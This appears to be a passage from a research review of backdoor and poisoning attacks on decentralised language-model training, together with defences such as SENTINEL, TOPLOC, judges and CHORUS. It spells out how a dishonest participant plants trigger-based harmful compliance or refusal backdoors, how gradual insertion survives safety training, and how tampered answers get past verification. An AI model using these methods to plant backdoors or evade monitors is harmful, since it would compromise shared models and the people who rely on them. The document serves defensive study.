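Ersoy and colleagues carried out such an attack two years later. They used a Llama model with 1 billion weights, already trained to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They divided it into four stages of four layers each and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The attacker controlled the second stage and tried to make the model answer harmful requests whenever the prompt ended with a certain word.

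The attacker does most of its work before the joint training begins. It takes the published model, freezes every layer outside its own stage, and trains its four layers on a public collection of harmful requests, each with a good and a bad answer. The model learns to give the bad answer when a request contains the trigger and the good answer otherwise. The attacker then subtracts the original weights from the new ones to get the changes that turn a normal second stage into a backdoored one.

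During the joint training, the attacker runs its stage as agreed but adds a small portion of these changes at intervals until it has added them all. It needs no access to the finance data. Because the method adds to the current weights instead of replacing them with the prepared ones, the stage keeps most of what it has learned from the other participants' data.

The finished model answered 94% of harmful requests that contained the trigger, according to Llama Guard, an automatic safety classifier. A model fine-tuned without the attack answered about 20%, probably because training on finance conversations had made it less likely to refuse. The attack therefore accounts for about 74 percentage points. *Backdoor in the Middle*, a paper by researchers including two from the company Gensyn, reports that the backdoored model behaved much like the clean one when the trigger was absent.

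A client that judged the work by the validation loss, which hardly changed, would have accepted the model.

### Why gradual insertion lasted longer

Ersoy and colleagues then trained the finished model to refuse harmful requests, as a cautious client might. The backdoor still worked for more than 60% of the requests. When the attacker instead added the whole change in one step at the start of fine-tuning, the safety training removed the effect.

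Gensyn explains that adding the backdoor in small portions avoids disrupting the main training. Adding it all at once caused a large jump in the validation loss, and training changes the weights that produce a high loss, which probably undid part of the backdoor. A small portion disturbs the model much less, so training does little to correct it, and the other stages can adjust to it while they learn the finance task.

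Timing may also have mattered. A change added at the start has to survive all the later fine-tuning, while the later portions of a gradual change have to survive less of it. Backdoors in federated learning similarly fade once the attacker stops. The published comparison cannot separate the two explanations, because the attacker made the sudden change only at the beginning.

It is also uncertain whether the sudden backdoor was gone. Ersoy and colleagues measured how often the model answered, which does not show whether the altered layers could become active again. Sanderson and colleagues concluded from their experiments that alignment training deactivates backdoors from an earlier stage without eliminating them.

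The gradual backdoor survived safety training, whereas clean preference training almost eliminated a backdoor in Sanderson and colleagues' own test. Ersoy and colleagues' safety training was fairly mild, with a learning rate one tenth of that used in fine-tuning. A stronger version might have removed more of the backdoor, though the model might also have lost some of what it had learned about finance. The 60% figure therefore applies to one kind of safety training and may not hold for another.

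### How far the result applies

The experiment covers one small model, one dataset and one stage. The main figures come from the best of several insertion schedules, and the paper gives no range across repeated runs. Ersoy and colleagues expect the attack to work in reinforcement learning too but did not test this. They leave adapters for later research.

The attacker also needs to know the starting model. Ersoy and colleagues consider this realistic, because a company that trains a model with strangers must either reveal it to them or use encryption that is far too slow for training. The assumption holds for fine-tuning a published model. But pretraining starts from random weights, and a participant may never receive the stages held by others, so it could not prepare a backdoor in the same way.

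Organisers could keep the assignment of layers secret until the run begins, but an attacker could prepare a separate change for every possible stage. With only a few stages, this would not add much work.

The most important limitation is that only the attacker held a copy of the second stage. If several workers had held copies, the organisers could have compared their messages or weights, and averaging the copies would have diluted the attacker's change. The paper tests neither of these defences, nor any other. It shows that one participant in the middle of an unprotected pipeline can insert a backdoor, but it gives no success rate for a pipeline in which at least one honest participant holds a copy of each stage.

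### SENTINEL: comparing messages with a running average

Once several workers run the same stage, the organisers can check them without repeating their work. SENTINEL, which Dolatabadi and colleagues published in March 2026, does this by placing trusted computers called verifiers between the stages. Every message passes through a verifier, which compares it with what workers at that stage normally send.

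The verifier's reference is a running average of the activations, calculated like the momentum that Karimireddy and colleagues use, but over all the workers at a stage. If the old value has a weight of 0.9, an entry of 2.0 in the reference becomes 2.05 when the workers' average for that entry is 2.5 in the current step. The reference follows the model as it learns but changes only a little in any single step. The verifier keeps a second running average for the gradients in the backward pass.

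This memory matters because the messages in one step vary a lot. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested a check that compared messages only with the current step's average, while malicious workers sent outdated activations. It caught all the attackers, but 77% of the workers it flagged were honest, and the final loss was 6.25. With the running average, the check flagged only attackers, and the final loss was 3.83.

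The verifier measures the distance between a message and the reference in four ways. It calculates the average difference between their entries, and the difference after putting both on the same scale. It also counts how many entries have opposite signs and compares the overall distributions of their values using the sliced Wasserstein distance. A worker becomes a suspect if any of the four is abnormal. In a test with mixed attacks, all four together did better than any one alone.

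What counts as abnormal depends on recent history. The verifier collects the distances of messages it has accepted and finds their median and their lower and upper quartiles, which enclose the middle half of the values. It flags a new distance *d* if

|d − median| ≥ k × (upper quartile − lower quartile).

Suppose the quartiles are 0.8 and 1.2 and the median is 1.0. With *k* = 1.5, a common choice in statistics, the verifier flags distances of 0.4 or less and 1.6 or more. The system raises or lowers *k* during training to keep false alarms rare, for example below 1%.

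A bad message also makes the honest workers after it look suspicious. If a worker at stage 3 sends zeros, the honest worker at stage 4 will produce strange activations from them. The verifier that flags stage 3 therefore warns the verifiers of later stages, which do not count that batch against their workers or use it to update their references. In the backward pass, the affected workers receive the stored average gradient so that training can continue. The system bans a worker immediately for one extreme deviation. Smaller deviations lead to a ban only if they accumulate, and the system clears them after a period of good behaviour.

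### What SENTINEL caught

Most experiments used a model with 600 million weights and 128 workers, divided into 16 stages of eight. In one set of experiments, three of the eight workers in each stage were malicious, and each used a randomly chosen kind of sabotage. On three text collections, SENTINEL detected between 87% and 92% of the malicious workers, and between 82% and 92% of the workers it flagged were malicious. The final loss was within 0.02 of the loss in a run without attackers.

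The largest model had 4 billion weights and was trained by 176 workers. SENTINEL caught 69% of the malicious workers, a lower share than for the smaller model, and 95% of those it flagged were malicious. The loss was 3.71, close to the 3.67 reached without an attack. Dolatabadi and colleagues were limited to small batches and 5,000 training steps for this model.

In one test, malicious workers training a model with 1.2 billion weights sent outdated activations. SENTINEL caught all of these workers, but more than 60% of the workers it flagged were honest. In an open run, false alarms at this rate would exclude many honest participants.

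These results depend on several assumptions. The verifiers must be trustworthy, so the organisers would have to run them. This is affordable because a verifier needs no graphics card, and Dolatabadi and colleagues estimate that it costs about $0.15 an hour, compared with $1.21 for a worker. The first and last stages must also be honest, and malicious workers must be a minority in every stage. Training must start with only honest workers so that the verifiers can learn what normal messages look like, which took 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the experiments.

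Ersoy and colleagues' attack would not satisfy the minority condition, because with one worker per stage, the attacker would be the whole stage and the running average would consist of its own messages.

### Why a backdoor is a different problem

Dolatabadi and colleagues designed SENTINEL to defend against disruption. The weak attacks it failed to detect at all raised the final loss by at most about 0.17. Missing them is a sensible compromise for disruption, since an attack that barely changes the messages usually does little harm. SENTINEL's convergence theorem likewise bounds the harm in terms of how far a message may deviate.

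A backdoor breaks this connection. The second stage in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment gave correct results for its altered weights, and the whole model performed normally on ordinary finance text. A verifier would have to detect the altered weights from activations that might look unremarkable unless the trigger was present. The trigger did not need to appear in the training text, because the attacker had already taught its layers to recognise it.

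If a stage has several copies, the altered weights would enter the model when the workers average their weights or updates. Dolatabadi and colleagues leave dishonest behaviour during this averaging to other defences. They tested SENTINEL combined with Krum and with a related rule, Bulyan, and training still worked well. But the attackers in that test tampered with the messages between stages, so the test does not show whether either combination would stop a worker that altered its weights.

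Gensyn warns that verification based on learning may provide no security against its attack, since training metrics and task performance look normal. The experiment supports this for a client that watches only the validation loss, but leaves open whether it holds for SENTINEL, which examines the activations. The gradual changes might make the attacker's activations differ from those of honest workers on the same stage. A direct test would have to give each stage several workers and measure both the backdoor's success and how many honest workers are flagged.

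### Pluralis-8B: many workers for each stage

Pluralis, the company behind SENTINEL, completed a large open pipeline run in June 2026 and described it in July. Avraham and colleagues used a system called Agora to train Pluralis-8B on 500 billion tokens. The model has 32 main layers, split into seven stages. Pluralis kept the first and last stages, with six layers each, on its own machines. Contributors could join only the five stages in between, which held the other 20 layers.

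Each middle stage had four machines run by Pluralis and about twelve run by contributors. For every batch, a separate program called a trainer picked one machine per stage, favouring faster ones, and relayed the activations from stage to stage. The machines in a stage each trained their own copy of it and averaged part of their weights every 20 steps. Averaging every weight once took 400 steps, or more than six hours.

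Over the 40 days, 330 contributed machines took part, but the run admitted only about 60 at a time. Pluralis ran another 44 workers, about 42% of the total at any moment. The relative influence of one contributed machine therefore depends on whether it is compared with the other contributed machines or with all the workers.

| One contributed machine, as a share of | Number | Compromised share |
|---|---|---|
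| All machines contributed during the run | 330 | 0.3% |
| Workers connected at one time, including Pluralis's | about 104 | 1% |
| Contributed machines connected at one time | about 60 | 1.7% |
| Workers in its own stage | about 16 | 6% |

The last share corresponds most closely to the attacker's position in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment, where that share was 100%. If one of 16 equally active workers adds a prepared change to its copy, averaging leaves about 6% of that change in each copy. An attacker that stays in the run can add more of the change before the next round, as in federated learning, so averaging slows the attack but may not stop it.

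Four trusted machines in each stage also make it harder for attackers to deprive the stage of an honest majority, because they would need eight of its twelve contributor places. Avraham and colleagues thank 176 node operators, which comes to fewer than two contributed machines each on average. Contributors also could not choose their stage, because Pluralis assigned each newcomer to a stage that needed more capacity.

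However, an honest majority protects the weights only if the system uses it to reject unusual contributions. Avraham and colleagues describe an average weighted by how much text each worker had processed, with no rule like Krum. Only Pluralis's machines calculated this average, mainly because their connections were reliable. These machines received every contributor's weights, a twentieth at a time, so in principle they could have compared those weights with the ones from Pluralis's own workers.

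Such a comparison would have to allow for large differences between honest workers' copies. Each worker trained separately between averaging rounds, and the copies drifted apart slightly more than their average moved. Avraham and colleagues measured this only on Pluralis's machines and expect contributors' copies to differ more.

A contributor to Pluralis-8B would also have had difficulty preparing a backdoor the way Ersoy and colleagues did. Each worker received only the weights of its own stage, and even someone with machines in all five middle stages would have lacked the weights of the first and last. The model's weights also changed throughout the run, so a modification prepared for one version might not work in a later one. This protection comes from keeping the model divided, and would not apply if participants used Agora to fine-tune a published model.

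### Who could join and what Pluralis checked

A central service called the Authorizer decided which machines could join. Contributors did not need approval by name, but they needed an account, a fast connection and suitable hardware, including at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory. The Authorizer could also check that other machines could reach a new machine and that the new machine was running an unmodified version of Pluralis's software.

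Each admitted machine received a signed credential that expired after a short time. Other machines checked the signature before exchanging data, so a stranger could not bypass the Authorizer by contacting them directly. Pluralis could exclude a machine by refusing to renew its credential, or bar every machine belonging to the same account. This lets the organisers remove an attacker they have identified, but it does not help them find one.

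During the run, another service, the Health Monitor, compared the machines present with the admission records and checked that each was working on its assigned stage. It accepted progress reports only from trainers with the right signature. These checks establish who is connected and in which role, but Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the operator has no privileged way to look inside a contributor's machine and confirm that it is doing its work.

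Two features intended for stability may also hinder an attacker. Only Pluralis's machines trained the model for the first 5,000 of 60,000 steps, which would also suit the honest start that SENTINEL uses. Later, a newcomer with outdated weights had to catch up for 500 steps, or about eight hours, before its weights counted in the average. Someone who joined briefly would therefore have had little or no influence.

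Joining the run was also slow. Contributors' computers sent 3.3 million requests to join from 612 internet addresses, and the Authorizer rejected 99.98% of the requests. Addresses that were eventually admitted waited a median of 5.8 hours. Of the rejections, 89% occurred because the run was full and 10.5% because the request was malformed. Fewer than 0.5% had other causes, such as unreachable machines, invalid access codes, and outdated or modified software. These figures combine harmless faults with possible tampering, so they cannot be used to work out how many people tried to interfere.

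Avraham and colleagues trained Pluralis-8B to a final training loss of 2.41. Its loss stayed close to that of a comparable central run over the 27,000 steps for which they trained both. They tested what happened when workers were slow, disconnected or failed to exchange weights, but they report no test with malicious workers and no search for a backdoor. Their paper also describes no SENTINEL-style check of the messages between stages, although the trainers that relayed those messages could have performed one.

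Pluralis expects attackers. Avraham and colleagues write in Agora's documentation that a long run will eventually include participants "who join with the intent to disrupt". For an earlier run, Pluralis described its check of participants' software as "a weak form of verification". It planned to add checks on each stage's work and training methods that tolerate Byzantine participants.

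## Shared reinforcement learning: poisoned answers that earn full reward

In shared reinforcement learning, participants can train together by exchanging written answers instead of weights or activations. Attacks are not easy to stop, even though everyone can read the answers. Blagoev and colleagues showed in November 2025 that one dishonest participant can teach the others' models an unwanted behaviour by including it in answers that are otherwise correct. Most of the behaviours they tested are not backdoors, because they appear in every answer. Other researchers have planted backdoors with the same training method, but only in runs where one organisation did all the training.

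### One reward for the whole answer

GRPO, the training method in these experiments, compares each answer with the others to the same question. The advantage Aᵢ of answer *i* is its reward (usually 1 for a correct result and 0 for a wrong one) minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation. Training adjusts the weights to increase the sum

Σ Aᵢ × log Pᵢ,

where Pᵢ is the probability that the model would write answer *i*. The model becomes more likely to write answers with a positive advantage and less likely to write those with a negative one. With four answers to a question, the advantages depend on how many are correct.

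| Correct answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 of 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 of 4 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 of 4 | 0 | none |

The log-probability of an answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its words, and the advantage multiplies every term equally. If the only correct answer in a group of four begins with an irrelevant phrase, the phrase gets the same advantage, +1.73, as the calculation that solved the problem. The phrase isn't penalised, because the rule doesn't check it and the three wrong answers don't contain it.

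To exploit this, the attacker has to submit correct answers. That is usually easy, because participants need the solutions to score each other's work, and many public datasets include them. Withholding the solutions did not help in Blagoev and colleagues' tests, since the attackers could use the model to work out the probable answers.

### Four unwanted behaviours

Blagoev and colleagues trained groups of four models with about 1.5 billion weights each. One participant in each group was malicious and supplied a quarter of all answers. The models solved mathematics problems, either in words or by writing a program. Each round had 32 questions, with 12 answers to each. The results are averages of five runs of 100 rounds each.

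| Behaviour | When it appears | Effect on honest participants' models |
|---|---|---|
| Inserted phrase | In every answer | Almost 100% of answers after 40 rounds |
| Needless length | In every answer | Answers more than twice as long |
| Import of the attacker's code library | In programs generally | Just over 50% of programs |
| False arithmetic (two and two make five) | When a problem involves adding or multiplying two and two | About 90% of such cases |

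The last two rates depend on narrow definitions of success. Honest models sometimes gave another wrong result for two plus two, which did not count, and they did much worse on new problems that required this calculation. They also sometimes imported the attacker's library without using it, which did not count either, although importing a Python library is enough to run code in it. The 50% rate for the attack on programs therefore probably understates the danger.

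Only the false arithmetic depends on the question's content, so only this behaviour fits the definition of a backdoor. Its trigger is a very common calculation, so ordinary mathematics tests would reveal the damage. A rarer trigger would be harder to find, but the attacker would have fewer suitable questions for teaching the behaviour.

### How the attacker's share matters

The participants can divide the work in two ways. In what Blagoev and colleagues call horizontal training, all participants answer the same questions, so each of four participants writes three of the 12 answers to each question. In vertical training, each participant chooses its own questions and writes all 12 answers to each. The attacker writes a quarter of all answers in both cases, but in vertical training its answers don't compete with honest ones.

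When the researchers reduced the attacker's share, the inserted phrase eventually stopped spreading in horizontal training, but the false arithmetic taught in vertical training spread almost as well as before.

Even in horizontal training, an attacker's influence shrinks more slowly than its share. Suppose that a share *q* of the answers to a question is poisoned but correct, and that all the honest answers are wrong. The mean reward is then *q*, the standard deviation is √(q(1 − q)), and the combined effect of the poisoned answers is

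q × (1 − q) / √(q(1 − q)) = √(q(1 − q)).

The effect is 0.43 when the attacker supplies a quarter of the answers and 0.22 when it supplies a twentieth, so one fifth as many answers have about half the effect. The effect weakens as honest participants get more answers right, because the attacker's correct answers stand out less.

The attacks also worked on models with 3 billion weights, where some passed a 50% success rate within 20 rounds. Most attacks took longer than on the smaller models. This fits the calculation, since larger models solve more problems correctly. The attack on programs did poorly, but the attack on length became more effective.

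### Checking probabilities and asking a judge

Robust averaging rules such as Krum compare lists of numbers, so they do not apply to text. Rejecting answers with unusual rewards would also work poorly, because correct answers from honest participants are unusual early in training and the model needs them to learn. Blagoev and colleagues tried a standard penalty for moving too far from the starting model, but it gave little protection and slowed learning from honest answers.

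The first of the two main defences checks how probable an answer is. Each participant runs a received answer through its own copy of the model, in a single pass, and rejects it if it contains a word that the model would not have chosen at that point. This check takes little compute, and it stopped the inserted phrase and the code import.

However, the check detected only about 20% of the answers with false arithmetic, according to Blagoev and colleagues' blog post on the work. Small models assign a reasonably high probability to "5" after "2 + 2 =", even though it is wrong. The check also missed the length attack, because the long answers came from the shared model and contained nothing improbable.

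The probability check requires all participants to hold the same weights. In a group with different models, one model may assign a low probability to another's honest answer. *Sharing is Caring* (Amico, Andrade and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system from the company Gensyn, in which thousands of volunteers trained small models of various types on their own hardware.

In a controlled test with eight identical models, those that took half of their training material from the others earned 94% more total reward than models that trained alone. Amico and colleagues also found that they didn't need a separate reward for correct formatting, because the right format spread through the group almost immediately. An attacker's phrase could spread in the same way. Participants can limit their exposure by using fewer outside answers, but they then lose some of the benefit of sharing.

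The second defence works with any mixture of models. A separate language model judges whether an answer is correct and free of irrelevant or malicious content, and the new reward is

reward = rule's reward × judge's verdict,

where the verdict is 1 for an acceptable answer and 0 for a rejected one. A judge with 14 billion weights prevented the inserted phrase and the code import, although the blog post reports no success with code. The false arithmetic spread until about round 50, after which the honest models unlearned it.

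Blagoev and colleagues also tested several judges on 100 malicious answers of each of two types, and on honest solutions from the dataset.

| Judge | Accepted with inserted phrase | Accepted with false arithmetic | Accepted honest solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 billion weights, reasons first | 3.75% | 1.54% | 74.75% |
| 14 billion weights, verdict only | 86% | 19.44% | 95% |
| 7 billion weights, reasons first | 38% | 7.4% | 83.2% |
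| 32 billion weights, reasons first | 37% | 1.23% | 96% |

The judge that caught the most inserted phrases also rejected a quarter of the honest solutions. If 25 of 100 answers contain the phrase and the other 75 are correct and honest, this judge would reject about 24 malicious answers and 19 honest ones. Those 19 would count as wrong, so training would make the model less likely to write them. The largest judge rejected few honest solutions but often missed the phrase, perhaps because it mainly checked the mathematics.

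The model in training failed completely when used as its own judge. It received rewards for solving problems but no feedback on its verdicts, and it ended up accepting everything.

None of these judges solves the problem of needless length, because a long answer can be correct and relevant throughout. Blagoev and colleagues suggest setting a maximum length for each task. They did not test attackers who adapt to a defence, but they expect some could get past a judge.

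### INTELLECT-2 and proof of the right model

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier and much larger run that anyone with suitable hardware could join. The company Prime Intellect trained a model with 32 billion weights on 285,000 mathematics and programming tasks. Contributors only generated answers, which took about 4.5 times as much computation as training. Trusted validators checked the answers before Prime Intellect's own machines used them to update the model. The system penalised and expelled any contributor whose answer file failed the checks.

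The central check was TOPLOC (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025), which is designed to verify that a contributor used the agreed model. As the model generates text, the contributor's computer records the 128 largest activations in the last layer every 32 tokens and compresses them into a 258-byte proof. A validator then runs the finished text through its own copy of the model and checks the activations against the proof. This can be up to 100 times faster than generating the text, because the validator already has all the tokens and can process them at once.

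The comparison allows for small differences because graphics cards can round numbers differently. The proof uses large activations because they are less sensitive to rounding. In Ong and colleagues' tests, at most 28 of the 128 values failed to match when the model and prompt were the same. At least 67 failed when someone had added a hidden instruction to the prompt, for example to advertise a vitamin supplement. TOPLOC also distinguished between four models without error.

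A valid proof shows that the agreed model processed this text after the agreed prompt, but not that the text is honest or harmless. Ong and colleagues acknowledge that TOPLOC does not verify how the words were chosen, and that slight changes to a model are much harder to detect. INTELLECT-2's validators therefore also checked the probabilities of the chosen words. This should make a strange phrase harder to insert, but it may not catch a plausible falsehood, as the false arithmetic in the smaller experiments showed.

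Two other features could hinder an attacker. A formula assigned the questions, and validators could recalculate it, so contributors could not pick questions that suited them. The reward also depended on length, because Prime Intellect wanted users to be able to set how long the model thinks:

total reward = task reward − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|.

An answer 2,000 tokens longer than requested loses 0.6, more than half of the reward for a correct result. This penalty should discourage needless length, although the model had not learned to follow the requested lengths precisely by the end of the run. Jaghouar and colleagues report no test with poisoned answers and no search for hidden behaviour in the finished model.

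### A paid run with real tampering

Participants in a later run did tamper with answers. Templar Research's *grail-v0* describes training a model with 1.5 billion weights on Bittensor, the network that also hosted Covenant-72B. Participants earned money for valid answers, and a central trainer updated the model. The model's accuracy on a set of competition problems rose from 12.7% to 47.6%.

Some participants changed the openings of answers so that they gave away the solution. Answers then became much shorter because the model no longer had to reason its way to the result. The run's proof, which was similar to TOPLOC, did not reveal the changes. Templar Research added a check on word probabilities, but it sometimes flagged honest answers. Validators therefore ban a participant only if a large share of its sampled answers fail. The participants presumably did this for money, but they were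 altering the text that a shared model learned from, as a backdoor attacker would.

The trainer also uses new answers while validators are still checking them. According to Templar Research, a cheating participant can influence only one six-minute window before the validators notice, and this did not destabilise training. A window contains about three training steps, while the attacks in Blagoev and colleagues' experiments took tens of rounds. One window is therefore probably too short to teach a new behaviour, but this protection works only if the validators recognise the answers as bad.

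The number of compromised participants would be a poor guide to the share of compromised answers in this run. One high-end graphics card with the standard software produced about 128 answers per window, while the most productive participant delivered more than 7,000. Pay rises with the fourth power of a participant's share of the answers. Like the pay formula behind Covenant-72B, this discourages people from splitting their output among several names, but it also favours a few very large contributors. If one of them were dishonest, it could supply a large part of the training material.

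### Rare triggers

Nobody appears to have published a test in which a participant teaches others a rare trigger through shared answers, but experiments in centralised training show that GRPO can produce such a backdoor. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) added 200 poisoned questions to 8,000 to 13,000 normal ones. On the poisoned questions, the model could earn the reward only if it also complied with a harmful request.

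Across five models with 3 to 14 billion weights, the backdoored versions complied with 61–76% of harmful requests that contained the trigger. Versions trained only on the normal questions complied with 11–26% of the same requests. The two versions were about equally safe without the trigger, and they scored about the same on general tests.

The attacker in this experiment supplied only questions, and the model wrote the answers. In a run like INTELLECT-2, such questions would have to enter through the dataset. TOPLOC would not detect the attack, since the right model would have written every answer.

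A shared run could also strengthen a backdoor that was already in its starting model. Lai and colleagues used clean GRPO to amplify a hidden tendency to send questions to an attacker's server. They also tested a version triggered by a standard instruction from multiple-choice tests. After training, a model with 8 billion weights contacted the server for about 30% of new questions with the trigger and none without it. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the rates were about 73% with the trigger and 7% without it.

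The server could also use the shared reward to influence answers to other questions. When it added a product recommendation to its correct solutions, the 8-billion-weight model copied the recommendation and earned the reward for the whole text. The model later named the recommended brand in 68% of its answers to new questions about 3D printers, up from 7%, even when it did not contact the server. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to copy the recommendation.

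Lai and colleagues asked a language model to look for suspicious behaviour in a sample of the training transcripts. With the best instructions they found, the model flagged 22 transcripts, only one of which contained a call to the attacker's server. They think a reviewer looking specifically for unusual tool use would probably notice the calls. The judge in the shared-answer experiments had a similar advantage, because its instructions told it to check every calculation and reject irrelevant text.

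## Joint fine-tuning: backdoored adapters and how peers reject them

When organisations fine-tune a model by exchanging adapters, a single dishonest participant can backdoor the models of others that never trained on a poisoned example. Biswas and colleagues, most of them at the Swiss university EPFL, showed this in September 2026 in a network of 16 participants. One attacker trained its adapter to refuse any request containing a made-up word. By the last rounds, its three neighbours' models refused an average of 48% to 63% of harmless test requests containing the word, depending on the model and dataset.

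The same study presents CHORUS, a defence in which all participants that receive an adapter test it and compare their results. CHORUS kept the average refusal rate at or below 2.2%. However, the researchers designed and tested it only for backdoors that make a model refuse, and it needs an honest majority in every neighbourhood.

### How a backdoor travels through honest participants

The experiment ran for 24 rounds, and each participant exchanged adapters with three neighbours. The attacker poisoned 600 of its training examples. It ignored the adapters it received, so averaging never diluted its backdoor.

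A smaller, hypothetical network shows how the backdoor spreads. Participants A, B, C and D form a line, and each exchanges adapters only with its neighbours. A is the attacker. If we treat A's adapter as 100% backdoored and the others as 0%, and ignore the effect of training on clean data, B reaches 33% in round 1 by averaging A's adapter with two clean ones, its own and C's. C is still clean, because B sent its adapter before merging A's. In round 2, B sends C an adapter that is one-third backdoored, and C rises to 11%.

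| After round | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 44% | 11% | 0% |
| 3 | 52% | 19% | 6% |
| 4 | 57% | 25% | 12% |

D receives part of the backdoor in round 3 without contact with A, because two honest participants have passed it on. If nothing counteracted the spread, all three would approach 100%, since A's adapter never changes. Honest training probably slows the spread only a little, because clean data doesn't contain the trigger.

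In the real experiment, the attacker was one of 16 participants, or about 6%, but its adapter made up a quarter of each neighbour's average. The attack was still hard to notice at first, because the worst-affected honest model's refusal rate stayed close to the 5% seen without an attacker for the first twelve rounds. It then climbed steeply, reaching 78% by the last round, averaged over three runs.

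Biswas and colleagues do not explain the delay. A likely reason is that a model refuses only when a refusal becomes more probable than a normal answer, so the backdoor can build up in the weights for some time before it changes the model's output. An organisation that tested its model in round ten would have found almost nothing, even if it had known the trigger. The researchers conclude that the attacker's direct neighbours must reject the adapter before merging it.

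Across all the models and datasets, the worst-affected participant's refusal rate over the last three rounds varied between runs from 40% to 100%. Each measurement used only 20 test requests per round.

### Testing whether an adapter copies a refusal

A participant that receives only three adapters has too few to know what a normal one looks like, but it can test each adapter's behaviour on its own copy of the base model. CHORUS runs two such tests, one for imitation and one for memorised text, and rejects an adapter that fails either.

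The imitation test takes its main idea from *ICLScan* (2025), a method for checking a language model that the user can query but not inspect. It relies on language models' tendency to imitate examples in their prompt. The participant writes prompts with three worked examples followed by a new request. Two examples are ordinary. In the third, the participant inserts a random word into the request and answers it with a refusal, then puts the same word into the new request.

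A clean model usually ignores the odd example in the prompt and answers. A backdoored model copies the example's refusal much more readily, because it has already learned to refuse when an unusual word appears. The participant tries 30 such prompts and suspects a backdoor if the model refuses more than 25% of them.

The random word does not have to be the attacker's trigger, so the defender does not need to guess the trigger. Biswas and colleagues tried six words, and even "the" worked to some extent. When all participants had similar data, the attacker's adapter refused 60% of the prompts with "the", while a clean adapter refused 7%. The test therefore measures a general tendency to copy refusals.

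This readiness fades as training continues. The attacker's average score fell from 93% in round 3 to 47% in round 24, while honest adapters stayed at about 10% or less. The researchers think the attacker's adapter gradually memorised its own trigger and refusal, so examples in the prompt affected it less.

A participant may therefore miss a backdoor when it tests alone. In CHORUS, everyone who receives the same adapter shares their score, and they all reject the adapter if more than half of the scores exceed 25%. Counting high scores is safer than averaging all the scores. Suppose two honest participants measure 5% and 8% for an honest adapter, and a dishonest one reports 100%. The average would be 38%, but only one of the three scores exceeds 25%, so they accept the adapter.

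### Looking for a memorised refusal

The participant uses the memory test to find the text of the refusal. The prompts are similar, but the example with the random word now has a helpful answer. Nothing in the prompt encourages a refusal, so any refusal must come from the model's weights. The participant collects phrases that recur in the model's most probable answers and exchanges them with the other receivers.

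It then measures how much an example of a phrase *y* in the prompt raises the probability that the model will write *y*:

gain = average of [log P(*y*, with the example) − log P(*y*, without it)],

where the logarithms are averages per token. A model that has never learned the phrase becomes much more likely to write it after seeing it. A model that has memorised the phrase was already likely to write it, so its gain is close to zero.

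The participant also measures the gain for its own adapter and calculates

ratio = gain of the received adapter / gain of its own adapter.

In one experimental case, the attacker taught its adapter a refusal beginning "I'm sorry, but as an AI assistant". The honest participant's gain was 1.07, so the example made each token almost three times as probable. The attacker's gain was −0.08, a ratio of −0.07. CHORUS rejects an adapter if the ratio for any phrase is below 0.1.

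Every model has also learned many harmless phrases, such as "Here is the". CHORUS leaves these out because they also have little effect on the participant's own adapter. The test therefore depends on that adapter being clean. If it had already absorbed the backdoor, the attacker's refusal would look like one of these common phrases, so participants need to start testing in the first round.

The limit of 0.1 separated every attacker from every honest participant in the runs with one to three attackers. The highest attacker ratio was 0.024, and the lowest honest ratio was 0.110. However, the researchers chose the limit from this gap, and the lowest honest ratio is only just above it, so other models or data might need a different limit.

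In the main setting, the imitation test caught 90% of the attacker's adapters and the memory test caught 92%, but together they caught all of them. The imitation test works from the first round but weakens later, while the memory test needs several rounds to collect phrases.

CHORUS also keeps a record of each neighbour. After two rejections in a row, a participant stops merging that neighbour's adapters, and after three more within five rounds it excludes the neighbour. It tests excluded neighbours again every ten rounds so that honest ones can rejoin. In the runs for which the study gives the timing, participants excluded the attackers in round 5. They never excluded an honest participant, so the experiments do not show how well readmission works.

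### Comparison with AlignIns

Biswas and colleagues compared CHORUS with AlignIns, a defence that examines the updates themselves. Xu, Zhang and Hu (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning via Direction Alignment Inspection*, designed it for a server that sees every update. The server first measures how closely each update points in the same direction as the shared model. It then takes the largest entries in the update and counts how many have the same sign, plus or minus, as most participants' entries for that weight. For both measures it calculates

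score = (value − median) / standard deviation

and rejects an update if either score is too far from zero. Finally, it shortens any remaining update that is unusually long.

The EPFL researchers adapted AlignIns so that each participant could apply it to the three adapters it received. The table gives the backdoor's average success rate among the attacker's neighbours and the share of honest adapters that each defence wrongly rejected. Alpaca and Dolly are public collections of instructions and answers.

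| Model and data | Success, no defence | Success, AlignIns | Success, CHORUS | Honest rejected, AlignIns | Honest rejected, CHORUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Alpaca | 48.2% | 23.0% | 1.9% | 37.3% | 0.1% |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat, Dolly | 53.0% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 34.3% | 2.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, Alpaca | 62.6% | 1.1% | 2.2% | 35.0% | 2.8% |
| Qwen3-8B, Dolly | 60.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 35.7% | 4.7% |

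Even with an ideal filter that knew who the attacker was, attack success rates were as high as 1.7%, because clean models sometimes refuse too. The small rates under CHORUS therefore reflect mostly or entirely ordinary refusals.

AlignIns stopped the backdoor in three of the four settings, although it missed between 3% and 25% of the attacker's adapters. The 23% in the first row comes mainly from one of the three runs, in which an honest participant's model refused every test request that contained the trigger.

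The main weakness of AlignIns was that it rejected more than a third of honest adapters. By default, it rejects any adapter with a value more than one standard deviation from the median, and a small group nearly always contains one. If three honest adapters have similarities of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.60, the standard deviation is about 0.04, so the third is almost two standard deviations from the median and is rejected. Using a larger group did not solve the problem, as AlignIns still rejected 48% of honest adapters in the first round when the researchers applied the sign check across all 16 participants. They did not report results for a looser limit.

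Wrongly rejecting adapters did little harm to the models in these tests. The final loss on new text was about 0.01 to 0.02 higher with AlignIns than with CHORUS. The participants drew their data from the same collection, and some examples appeared in several datasets, so each participant lost little by ignoring a neighbour. Hospitals with very different patients might lose more.

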